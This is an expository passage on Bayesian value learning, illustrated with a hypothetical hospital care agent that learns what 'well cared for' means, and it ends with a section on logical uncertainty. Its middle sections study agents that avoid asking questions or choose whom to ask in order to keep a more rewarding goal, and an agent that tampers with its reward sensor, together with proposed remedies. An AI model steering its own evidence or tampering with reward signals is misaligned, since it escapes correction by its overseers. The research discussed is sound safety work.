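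A designer may also give the agent a prior that differs from their own belief. A designer who is 95 per cent sure of v0 might still have the agent assign it only 0.5, because an overconfident agent asks too few questions. The 0.5 is then a way to control the agent's behaviour, and designers should judge it by whether the agent asks when it ought to. They should also record their own 0.95, because they would use it to estimate how well the agent is likely to do.

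## Updating on statements, examples and behaviour

The agent can use Bayes' rule to update its prior only if it has a likelihood for the evidence under each variant. Evidence about what "well cared for" means includes people's statements and labelled cases, designers' definitions, nurses' talk about their patients, and the behaviour of everyone on the ward. Each form of evidence needs its own likelihood model. Most of the AI work on such models dates from before 2025 and used toy problems or small simulated worlds. More recent theory has turned to evidence from people who misjudge what they are looking at.

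### Statements and silence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives the simplest model. An AI is 90 per cent confident that an action X is "Friendly", Yudkowsky's name for the AI's goal, and a programmer may comment on X. The model represents the AI's beliefs about X and the programmer by counting how many of 100,000 possible worlds fit each case.

| | Says "Friendly" | Says "unFriendly" | Says nothing | Total |
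|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

The AI updates by keeping only the column that matches what it heard. If the programmer says "X is Friendly", the probability that X is Friendly rises to 72,000/72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmer says "X is unFriendly", the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000/9,009, or 99.90 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, the probability that X is Friendly rises to 95.24 per cent, because this programmer is more likely to remark on unFriendly actions than on Friendly ones.

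The figure for silence assumes that the programmer is paying attention. If there is an even chance that nobody is watching, silence has a probability of about 0.60 when X is Friendly and 0.545 when it is not, so it raises the probability that X is Friendly only from 90 to 90.8 per cent. An agent that kept the original model and counted five quiet hours as five separate silences would reach 99.8 per cent, even if the programmer had gone home. A care agent that learns from silence therefore needs to estimate whether anyone is watching.

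The AI also needs a reason to treat the programmers' words as evidence. In Yudkowsky's design, it believes that programmers are external objects that know what "Friendliness" refers to, and that their typed statements reflect that knowledge. But it believes this because the programmers typed it in. Yudkowsky accepts that this circularity cannot be removed, but he does not think it is fatal.

### Labelled cases

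Yudkowsky's table concerns a single action. With a prior over variants, a remark about one patient can also change what the agent expects for others. Suppose a carer who errs 10 per cent of the time repeats the nurse's earlier remark that a sedated, symptom-free patient is not well cared for. With the edit-distance prior, the update is now:

| Variant | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
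| v0: S and A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.643 |
| v1: S | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.018 |
| v2: A | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.161 |
| v3: S or A | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.018 |
| v4: S and A and C | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.161 |

Further remarks about sedated patients cannot separate v0, v2 and v4, but a remark about a different patient can. If the carer says that a symptom-free, alert patient is well cared for despite not having agreed to treatment, the probability of v4 drops to 0.021, the same as for v1 and for v3, while that of v0 rises to 0.75 and that of v2 to 0.19.

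This calculation assumes that the carer judged whichever patients happened to come up. If a teacher chooses the examples, the choice is evidence too. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people learn a new word from a few examples. A learner who hears the word applied to three Dalmatians will probably take it to mean Dalmatians rather than dogs, since three randomly chosen dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians. Their *size principle* makes this exact. If the teacher draws *n* examples at random from the extension of the concept, the likelihood is

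$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid v) = \left(\frac{1}{|v|}\right)^{n}$$

when all the examples fall under *v*, and 0 otherwise. Here |*v*| is the size of the extension, so the smallest concept that fits gains the most.

Suppose the hospital presents three model patients, all symptom-free, alert and willing. All five variants include them, so treating them as ordinary labels would leave the probabilities unchanged. The size principle instead favours variants that cover fewer kinds of patient, and v0 to v4 cover 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1 kinds respectively. After one example, v0 has a probability of 0.55 and v4 has 0.27. After three, v4 has 0.65 and v0 has 0.33.

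That inference is sound only if the hospital chose from everyone it considers well cared for. If the ward admits only patients who have agreed to treatment, every example had to be a willing patient, so the examples are not evidence for v4 over v0. Counting each kind of patient equally can also exaggerate the effect. If 90 per cent of symptom-free, alert patients have agreed, v4 covers 90 per cent as many people as v0. Three examples then favour v4 over v0 by 1.37 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 when each kind counts equally.

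### The goal as written

The designers' own definition is evidence as well. The edit-distance prior uses it by treating v0 as an attempt to write down the right concept, with a possible slip. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used it differently. Their example is Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava. They propose that the robot treat the function as an observation about what Alice wants, made with a particular environment in mind. The likelihood is

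$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

where *w̃* is the goal as written, *w*\* is the true goal, *M̃* is the environment the designer had in mind, φ(ξ) lists the features of a course of behaviour ξ, and β measures how good the designer is at writing goals. In other words, a designer is more likely to write a goal if it would have produced good behaviour, judged by the true goal, in that environment. If two possible true goals lead to the same behaviour there, the robot should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

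This removes v0's privileged position for the care agent. Suppose the hospital committee had in mind a ward where every patient was awake, in pain and willing to be treated, and where the only drug relieved pain without sedation. An agent maximising v0, v1 or v4 would give the drug. An agent maximising v2 or v3 would gain nothing by giving it, since an alert patient already satisfies both, so assume it does nothing. If the true concept is v0, v1 or v4, three of the five definitions would have worked on that ward, and a careful committee would write v0 with probability 1/3. If the true concept is v2 or v3, all five would have worked, and the probability is 1/5. Starting from equal priors, v0, v1 and v4 end up at 0.24 each, and v2 and v3 at 0.14 each.

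The edit-distance prior gave v0 a probability of 0.5 from the same document. The two methods make different assumptions about how the document was written. Inverse reward design suits an engineer who adjusts a goal until the robot behaves well in tests. The edit-distance prior is a better fit for a committee that argued over each word, because it was probably trying to say what it meant. Designers have to choose between the two models or combine them in a single likelihood, because updating the edit-distance prior on the fact that the committee wrote v0 would count the document twice.

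The update is also hard to compute, because the agent must compare the written goal with every other goal the designer could have written, and each comparison requires working out how a robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate this by sampling alternative goals or by treating the written goal as a set of demonstrations. They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where lava appears only after the designer has written the goal. A robot that combined the resulting uncertainty about the goal with cautious planning avoided the lava.

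Two 2018 papers extended the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* combines several goals, each written for a different environment, into one posterior. A hospital could similarly write one definition of good care for surgery and another for the hospice, and the agent would look for a concept that explained both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* stresses that the true goal need not be among those the designer could have written. So v4 could be correct even if the committee's form had no field for consent, provided the agent's own list includes v4. But the agent still has to know which goals the designer was choosing among, which environment the designer had in mind and how the designer expected it to plan.

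### Word use

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to pragmatics, the study of how context adds to the literal meaning of words. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Bayesian models of this inference start with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. A speaker chooses words to inform that listener, and the real listener infers what the speaker meant from that choice.

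These models assume that everyone shares a dictionary. Bergen, Levy and Goodman dropped that assumption in their *lexical uncertainty* models, in which the listener considers several possible lexicons *L*. The probability that a speaker who said *u* meant *m* is then

$$P(m \mid u) \propto P(m) \sum_{L} P(L)\,P(u \mid m, L)$$

If each lexicon gives "well cared for" the meaning of one variant, the same calculation also yields a posterior over the variants.

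Suppose someone asks how a sedated patient is, and the nurse replies, "She's symptom-free." "Well cared for" would also be true of this patient under v1 or v3, but not under v0, v2 or v4. Suppose the nurse chooses among true descriptions in proportion to how precisely each identifies the kind of patient. "Symptom-free" covers four kinds, so it scores 1/4. Under v1, "well cared for" also scores 1/4, so the nurse's reply has a probability of 0.5. Under v3, "well cared for" covers six kinds and scores 1/6, so the reply has a probability of 0.6. Under the other variants, the probability is 1. Although the nurse never said "well cared for", the reply lowers the probability of v1 from 0.125 to 0.07 and raises that of v0 from 0.5 to 0.56.

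This sort of evidence is plentiful but easy to misread. If the question was about the patient's pain, the nurse had no reason to mention good care, so the reply is not evidence for or against any of the variants. The model needs to include what the speaker was trying to tell the listener as well as what the words could mean.

### Behaviour

People also show what they value by what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, usually assuming that they choose well apart from random errors. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that this inference fails if the observer and the person represent the situation differently. For example, an observer might infer that someone standing in a bicycle lane wants to be hit by a bicycle, when the person hasn't noticed the lane.

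Their remedy is to infer the reward *R* together with the person's *construal* *T̃*, a simplified model of what leads to what:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(R, \tilde{T})\,P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})$$

where ζ is the observed behaviour. They also give an upper limit on how much performance can differ between an agent that models the construal and one that assumes the person's model is accurate:

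$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

Here *T* describes how the world actually works, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The last factor is the largest mismatch between *T* and *T̃* across all states *s* and actions *a*. With a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 38 when γ is 0.95. The limit is a worst case, so the actual difference may be smaller. For large mismatches, the limit exceeds any possible difference. When γ is 0.9, for instance, two policies can differ by at most 20, but the formula gives a higher limit once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22.

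The researchers tested the idea on three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some obstacles had notches that simulated walkers could pass through, but some walkers treated the whole obstacle as solid. In the hardest scenario, a walker preferred pink but could reach it without using a notch in only one of the three mazes. The model that inferred only rewards assigned high probability to a preference for yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink.

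Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70 per cent correctly inferred the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation rests on only four scenarios, so the reward-only model's confident error is better evidence than the difference between the correlations. The researchers also knew in advance that notches were the feature people might overlook, and acknowledge that real settings have countless such features.

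A construal differs from a variant, because the walker was wrong about which squares were passable, not about what a word meant. But an agent that overlooks a construal can draw the wrong conclusion about variants. Suppose a ward stocks a sedative and a newer painkiller that leaves patients alert, and a nurse sedates a patient who is awake and in pain. The table gives illustrative probabilities that the nurse would give the sedative.

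| | Nurse has v1 in mind | Nurse has v0 in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both drugs | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Knows only the sedative | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If the agent assumes that every nurse knows both drugs, the action favours v1 over v0 by 5 to 1, which puts v1 ahead even though v0 started four times as probable. If half the nurses know only the sedative, the average probability of the action is 0.7 under v1 and 0.3 under v0. The action then favours v1 by only 2.3 to 1, and v0 stays ahead.

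Behaviour is also limited to the situations people have faced. In de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the example is a person who would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring such values from others. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, an AI can infer that she values being vaccinated. Formally, the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

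$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

An agent that knew the hospital valued its patients' trust could predict that the hospital would object to treating people against their will, even if the agent had never seen a patient refuse. However, this inference captures only the value of patients' agreement as a means to trust. If patients would never find out that the staff had treated them against their will, the agent might conclude that their agreement didn't matter. A hospital that valued agreement for its own sake would have a positive *r*(*o*), which the agent would have to learn in some other way.

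### Variants that the evidence cannot separate

Every model so far assumes something about how people's values lead to what they say or do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we cannot infer that assumption from behaviour alone. They represent a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. If a nurse reliably relieves pain, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting patients to be comfortable and being good at her job, or wanting them to suffer and being as bad as possible at achieving it.

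More observation doesn't help, because the result holds even if the agent can predict everything the nurse will do. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Some of the simplest are degenerate, such as one in which the nurse has no preferences and follows a fixed script. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little to the description, so a malicious and incompetent nurse is about as simple to describe as a kind and capable one. These claims about simplicity depend on the programming language used for the descriptions. Without any assumption about the planner, for any policy the agent chooses, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

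Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add *normative assumptions*, claims about people's rationality or goals that observation cannot establish. The likelihoods for the carer already include one, since they assume that carers are usually right. If the agent thought it equally likely that a carer was right 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time, the first label would have a probability of 0.5 under every variant, and the agent would learn nothing from it. With labels on enough kinds of patient, the agent could work out that the carer was reliable, but only because no variant on the list is the exact opposite of another. The list of variants is therefore also a normative assumption.

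Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe exactly what remains unknown when an evaluator misjudges what an AI has done. They treat a person's values as a set of weights on features. The evaluator's score for an observation is the sum of those weights, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The true value uses the same weights but the features that are really there. The ambiguity left after all the scores are in is

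$$\Lambda(\ker(E) \cap V)$$

where *V* is the set of weights that designers consider possible, *E* turns weights into the evaluator's scores, and Λ turns them into true values. The kernel of *E*, written ker(*E*), contains every change to the weights that would leave all the scores the same. The formula therefore gives the differences in true value that no score could have revealed.

In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, the scores are compatible with any weight on vulnerabilities, and an AI that learned from them could end up seeking vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even if the evaluator still misses the first one. But to learn this, the AI must know what the evaluator believed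 about each piece of code.

The care agent has the same problem if reviewers score videos of the ward that don't show who agreed to treatment. Every weight on consent, including a negative one, fits the scores equally well. Designers can detect this by comparing the odds of v4 against v0 before and after the update. If the odds are the same after a thousand scores, the scores contained no evidence about consent, and more scores of the same kind won't add any.

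Lang and Forré recognise that designers will rarely know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Designers can instead use a substitute model if it can represent everything the true belief model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test this.

### A wrong model of the teacher

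An agent may also become overconfident if it wrongly assumes that its teachers' errors are independent. Suppose five carers each say that a sedated patient is not well cared for. Under this assumption, the odds of v0 against v1 increase by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049, but the correct factor is 9 if four of the carers are repeating what the senior nurse told them.

The same problem arises when one person keeps repeating a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann note that methods that allow only for random errors go wrong in this case. A nurse who sedates patients whenever the ward is short-staffed may do so fifty times, and an agent that ignores staffing will count each occasion as new evidence for v1.

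Designers can check for this by having two carers label the same fifty patients. If each carer errs independently 10 per cent of the time, they should disagree on about nine. The chance of no disagreements is then about 1 in 20,000, so finding none would suggest that the carers are copying each other or share a bias. Twenty disagreements would suggest that they err more often than the agent assumes, or that they mean different things by the phrase. Carers can agree and still be wrong, so designers also need some patients for whom the hospital has settled the answer.

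### Agents that steer their own evidence

An agent that acts while it is still learning can influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or cause deaths, and gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which goal is right, and it knows the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, but if it stays uncertain, it expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids asking.

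If an ordinary Bayesian knew in advance what the answer would be, it would already believe it. Armstrong turns this into a requirement he calls *conservation of expected ethics*, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. The agent can still learn, since an answer may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the agent can't choose the direction in advance.

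That requirement turns out to be too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It expects to be told "the moral option is the hard one" if it asks. The answer would leave cake and death equally probable, so it satisfies the requirement. But it would also lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, and the agent would avoid hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires the expected probabilities to stay the same conditional on every fact *h*:

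$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

where *C*(*u*) is the claim that utility function *u* is correct and *a* is any action. He doubts whether anyone knows how to build such an agent. His alternative is to compensate the agent whenever its goal changes, so that it expects neither to gain nor to lose by the change. This makes it indifferent to correction. It also gives the agent no reason to seek correction, and the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present goal.

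*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an agent that can alter the sensor through which it learns. The agent plays chess and assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that values losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that values losing at +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, its update rule makes it certain of the second function, so it expects a utility of 1. The likelihood model is wrong because it treats the reward as a judgement on the game even though the agent produced it.

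Their remedy lets the agent take an action only if two predictions of the reward agree for every state the action might lead to. One prediction comes from the agent's model of the world, including its sensors, and the other comes from its beliefs about what is valuable. After tampering, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under the first prediction but 1/3 under the second, so the rule forbids tampering. Without tampering, losing has an expected utility of −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The designers don't have to list the possible kinds of tampering, but they must make the two sets of beliefs consistent at the start.

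In a toy simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state where the sensor falsely reported the maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent's permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor. Everitt and Hutter proved their result for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and left longer sequences as an open question. The restriction also doesn't stop people from tampering with the sensor.

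Armstrong and colleagues later measured how much an agent can lose by steering, using the example of the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. In their simulation, an agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 if banking is the right career, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the score, and the father stands closer than the mother. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. The counterfactual agent pursues the career the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her, which the researchers treated as the correct goal. The table shows each agent's average score by that goal.

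| What the agent believes beforehand | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | asks the mother needlessly: 9.5 | goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | avoids asking and takes the money: −0.1 | takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | asks the father: 2.45 | asks the mother: 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either career equally likely | asks the father: 5.2 | asks the father: 5.2 |

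In the second row, the standard agent expects to score 4.9, because its values stay evenly split as long as it doesn't ask. Its estimate therefore doesn't reveal the failure, and designers would have to compare the estimate with the correct goal to notice. The third row shows that conserving the expected probabilities is not enough, since the agent still picks the nearer parent, whose answer is wrong half the time.

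The counterfactual method works with any learning process. It replaces the goal "do what the message in this envelope will say" with "do what the message would have said if we had never switched you on". The agent can still write its own message, but doing so no longer gives it any information about its goal. Similarly, a care agent could aim to follow the answer the hospital would have given if the agent had not chosen whom to ask or how to word the question.

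This protection requires designers to settle a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to steering. They also point out that terms such as "asking" and "parent" need definitions. An agent could be as unsure about "what the hospital would have answered" as it is about "well cared for".

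## Handling consequences the agent has not worked out

Each update so far assumed that the agent could tell at once which patients a variant covers and which definitions are equivalent. Standard probability theory makes the same assumption about every logical question. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so two sentences that imply each other must have equal probability. Every logical truth must have probability 1. Philosophers call a reasoner who meets these conditions *logically omniscient*, because it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

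*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π to show how demanding perfect Bayesian reasoning is. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement. A perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

People plainly fall short of this, though Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that "credence" is a theoretical term and that the evidence is what people say and do. People say they don't know the 12th digit of π, complain about getting the wrong change when they have miscounted it, and make stupid moves at chess. The same caution applies to a care agent, which may store the rule "no more than 4 g in 24 hours" with probability 1 and still approve a dosing plan that breaks it.

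### Two definitions of one concept

"Not (not-S or not-A)" applies to the same patients as v0. If the grammar includes "not", a program that mutates wordings may list it as a separate variant, one edit away from v0. The edit-distance prior with a factor of 1/4 gives it a weight of 0.25, which raises the total weight from 2 to 2.25. Counting both wordings, the probability of v0 then rises from 0.5 to 1.25/2.25, or 0.556, although nobody has learned anything about the hospital.

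The replace operator can do more harm. If it may reuse a condition already in the definition, it turns v0 into "S and S", which is the same as v1, and "A and A", which is the same as v2. Adding these duplicates to the original five variants gives v0 a probability of 0.4, v1 and v2 0.2 each, and v3 and v4 0.1 each. The probability that "well cared for" applies to a sedated patient without symptoms then rises from 0.25 to 0.3, only because the program counts v1 and v2 twice.

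The obvious remedy is to merge equivalent definitions and give each concept the weight of its closest wording, but the agent can't always tell which definitions are equivalent. With three conditions, it can check by going through the eight kinds of patient. With 30, there are more than a billion kinds, and no known method is fast for every pair of definitions. If definitions can refer to all the whole numbers, no program can decide every case.

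Even a short definition can hide an equivalence. Compare two rules for safe dosing:

- D1: no 24-hour period contains more than 4 g of the drug.
- D2: no 24-hour period that starts with a dose contains more than 4 g of the drug.

D1 and D2 are equivalent, even though D2 covers fewer periods. If a period contains more than 4 g, sliding it forward until it starts with its own first dose loses no doses, so the shifted period also contains more than 4 g and breaks D2 as well. An agent that hasn't found this argument will treat D1 and D2 as rivals. If they agreed on a thousand patient charts, that would be evidence that they are equivalent, but not proof.

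### A definition that takes years to apply

An agent can also be sure of a definition without knowing whether a patient meets it. Suppose the hospital may have meant v5 = "S and A and L", where L means that no less toxic combination of the ward's drugs would also leave the patient symptom-free and alert. The agent has a simulator that predicts the effect of any combination, and the hospital accepts its predictions, so checking L requires only calculation. With 20 drugs there are about a million combinations, which the agent can check in 17 minutes at 1,000 per second. With 40 drugs, the same search takes 35 years.

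Suppose the agent has narrowed the variants down to v0, with probability 0.8, and v5, with probability 0.2. The patient is symptom-free and alert. The agent has finished 200 similar searches and L held in 150 of them, so it gives L a probability of 0.75. The probability that "well cared for" applies is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95. Finishing the search would change this to 1 if L holds and 0.8 if it doesn't. Asking the hospital what it meant would change it to 1 if the answer is v0 and 0.75 if it is v5.

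Now an experienced nurse, who can usually tell when a gentler treatment exists, says that this patient is not well cared for. We again assume that nurses are right nine times out of ten.

| | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 is correct, L is true | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.43 |
| v0 is correct, L is false | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| v5 is correct, L is true | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.11 |
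| v5 is correct, L is false | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.32 |

The probability of v5 rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and the probability that L is false rises from 0.25 to 0.46, so the nurse's remark is also evidence about the result of a calculation. If the agent then finishes the search and finds no gentler combination, the probability of v5 falls back to 0.2. If it finds one, the probability rises to 0.69.

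An agent that kept the figure of 0.43 but discarded the remark could not make this correction. Designers should therefore have the agent store its evidence and repeat the update whenever it finishes a relevant calculation.

### Coherence limited to what the agent has proved

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967. In his approach, anything the agent has not yet ruled out counts as a possibility, even if it is contradictory. The agent's probabilities must add up correctly over these possibilities, and each new proof removes some of them.

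Suppose an agent judging a dosing plan doesn't know that D1 and D2 are equivalent. It can see that any plan meeting D1 also meets D2, because D2 covers only some of the periods D1 covers. That leaves three possibilities, and the agent gives probability 0.7 to the plan meeting both rules, 0.1 to its meeting only D2 and 0.2 to its meeting neither. The probability that the plan meets D1 is then 0.7, and the probability that it meets D2 is 0.8.

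A bookmaker who knew the proof could sell the agent a bet on D2 for 80 cents and buy a bet on D1 from it for 70. The two bets always pay the same, so the agent loses 10 cents whatever happens. In standard theory, such a guaranteed loss (a "Dutch book") is a sign of irrationality. Under Hacking's standard, it shows only that the bookmaker knew some mathematics the agent did not. When the agent finds the proof, it deletes the possibility that the plan meets only D2 and rescales the probabilities of the other two to 0.78 and 0.22.

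Haim Gaifman's later version limits the requirement to a finite set of sentences that the reasoner is considering. That suits a care agent with a short list of variants, since its designers can choose the set and check every sentence in it.

Both standards are easy to implement but very lenient. They allow an agent that has proved nothing about a class of dosing plans to give each plan a 90 per cent chance of being safe, even if three-quarters of the similar plans it checked were dangerous. Garrabrant and his co-authors object that relaxing the rules until there is a proof does not settle what the probabilities should be before then.

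### A market that prices unproved claims

Their own answer, *logical induction*, treats probabilities as prices in a market. It has four parts:

1. **Theorems.** A slow process proves statements from a set of axioms and publishes more of them each day.
2. **Prices.** Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each sentence. A share is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
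3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that sees the history of prices and places orders. The time it takes to produce its orders may grow only polynomially with the number of days.
4. **Exploitation.** Each day, one can value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

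A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of this kind exploits it. This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book standard because it protects the reasoner only against betting strategies that an efficient program could find.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, the market could not settle at any price. If the trader's orders change continuously, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to construct a logical inductor. They combine the traders into one, include more of them each day, and set prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

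The two wordings of v0 illustrate the criterion. Suppose that for some patient "S and A" costs 50 cents and "not (not-S or not-A)" costs 40. A trader can gain 1 cent, whatever the patient's condition, by buying a tenth of a share in the cheaper sentence and selling a tenth of a share in the more expensive one. If a gap that large kept returning, the trader would make unlimited profits without risk, so in a logical inductor the gap must shrink towards zero.

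In the limit, the prices have every property that probability theory requires. Each price converges to a single value, which is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every statement the axioms refute. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* adds that provably equivalent statements end up with the same probability.

A logical inductor can also give a true claim a price near 1 before the claim has been proved. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of true claims whose proofs get steadily longer. The price of the *n*th claim on day *n* then approaches 1, however long its proof takes. One such series would be "D1 and D2 agree on plan 1", "D1 and D2 agree on plan 2", and so on. The inductor would eventually give each new claim in this series a price near 1, even if no one had discovered the argument about sliding the period forward.

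Where no pattern can be computed efficiently, the prices approach the relevant frequency, such as 10 per cent for a distant digit of π being a 7. Arbital gives the similar example of judging whether 67,867,967 is prime. About one in 18 numbers of that size is prime. Ruling out 2 and 5 as factors raises the chance to about one in seven, and also ruling out 3 raises it to about one in five.

### What the market does not guarantee

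None of these results applies to a particular day. For any desired accuracy, there is a day after which the prices in such a series are at least that accurate, but the theorem sets no limit on how late that day may be. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still satisfy the criterion. A hospital therefore can't infer from the theorems that its agent will have sensible probabilities during the years the hospital uses it.

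Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of managing logical uncertainty. They acknowledge that it uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to think about. The care agent could not use it to decide whether to spend the afternoon on L or on something else.

The calibration results for logical inductors are more practical for designers. A reasoner is *calibrated* if the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true about 80 per cent of the time. Logical inductors can appear badly calibrated for long stretches when the answers come in large clusters. In one example, each cluster is about ten times as long as the one before, and its claims are either all true or all false, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A reasoner would be right to give each claim a probability of 0.5,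 yet it might see a billion true claims in a row. But the average error shrinks to zero if the reasoner can work out the earlier answers before it has to predict the next one.

The care agent's figure of 0.75 for L is trustworthy only if the searches behind it resemble the present one. If the agent finishes all its 20-drug searches and abandons all its 40-drug searches, its record contains only the easy cases. A gentler combination is more likely to exist when there are more drugs to choose from, so 0.75 is probably too high for the 40-drug searches. The hospital can reduce the error by making the agent finish a random sample of searches at each size it can manage, then checking whether the figure changes with size.

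### Which probabilities a program can compute

No algorithm can reach the coherent prices in a finite time if the language is rich enough. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) explain why in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, starting from two conditions that Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be able to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally by computation.

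The conditions conflict. Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities, because another formula could then pick out the true sentences as the ones with probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out, so no program can compute them either. Mercier and colleagues require certainty only about what the axioms prove. Formulas can define some of the resulting probabilities, but programs still cannot compute them. A program that computed them could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether each probability was closer to 1 or to 0, and no program can do this for all of arithmetic. Logical induction avoids the contradiction because a program can compute each day's prices, but not the limit they approach.

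The result matters less to a hospital than to a theory of science. Probabilities can still be computed for sentences that refer only to numbers below a stated limit. Mercier and colleagues call this restriction "draconian", since scientific laws usually have no such limit. But a ward has finitely many patients, drugs and hours, so designers can express every variant in such sentences. A finite search then settles whether any definition applies, though it may take 35 years.

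### Changing probabilities without new observations

When the agent finishes its search for a gentler combination of drugs, its probability for v5 changes although it has observed nothing new about the patient or the hospital. On the textbook view, a Bayesian changes its probabilities only by conditioning on a proposition it has learned for certain. This raises the question of whether an agent that learns by thinking is still a Bayesian.

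It can be, if it treats the results of its calculations as evidence. Before hearing the nurse's remark, the agent gave L a probability of 0.75. Suppose that if a gentler combination exists, there is exactly one, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the search. After checking half the combinations and finding nothing, the agent can calculate:

$$P(L \mid \text{nothing found so far}) = \frac{0.75 \times 1}{0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.86$$

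This is Bayes' rule applied to Hacking's wider set of possibilities. A logically omniscient reasoner would not need the formula, because it would know the result of the search from the start.

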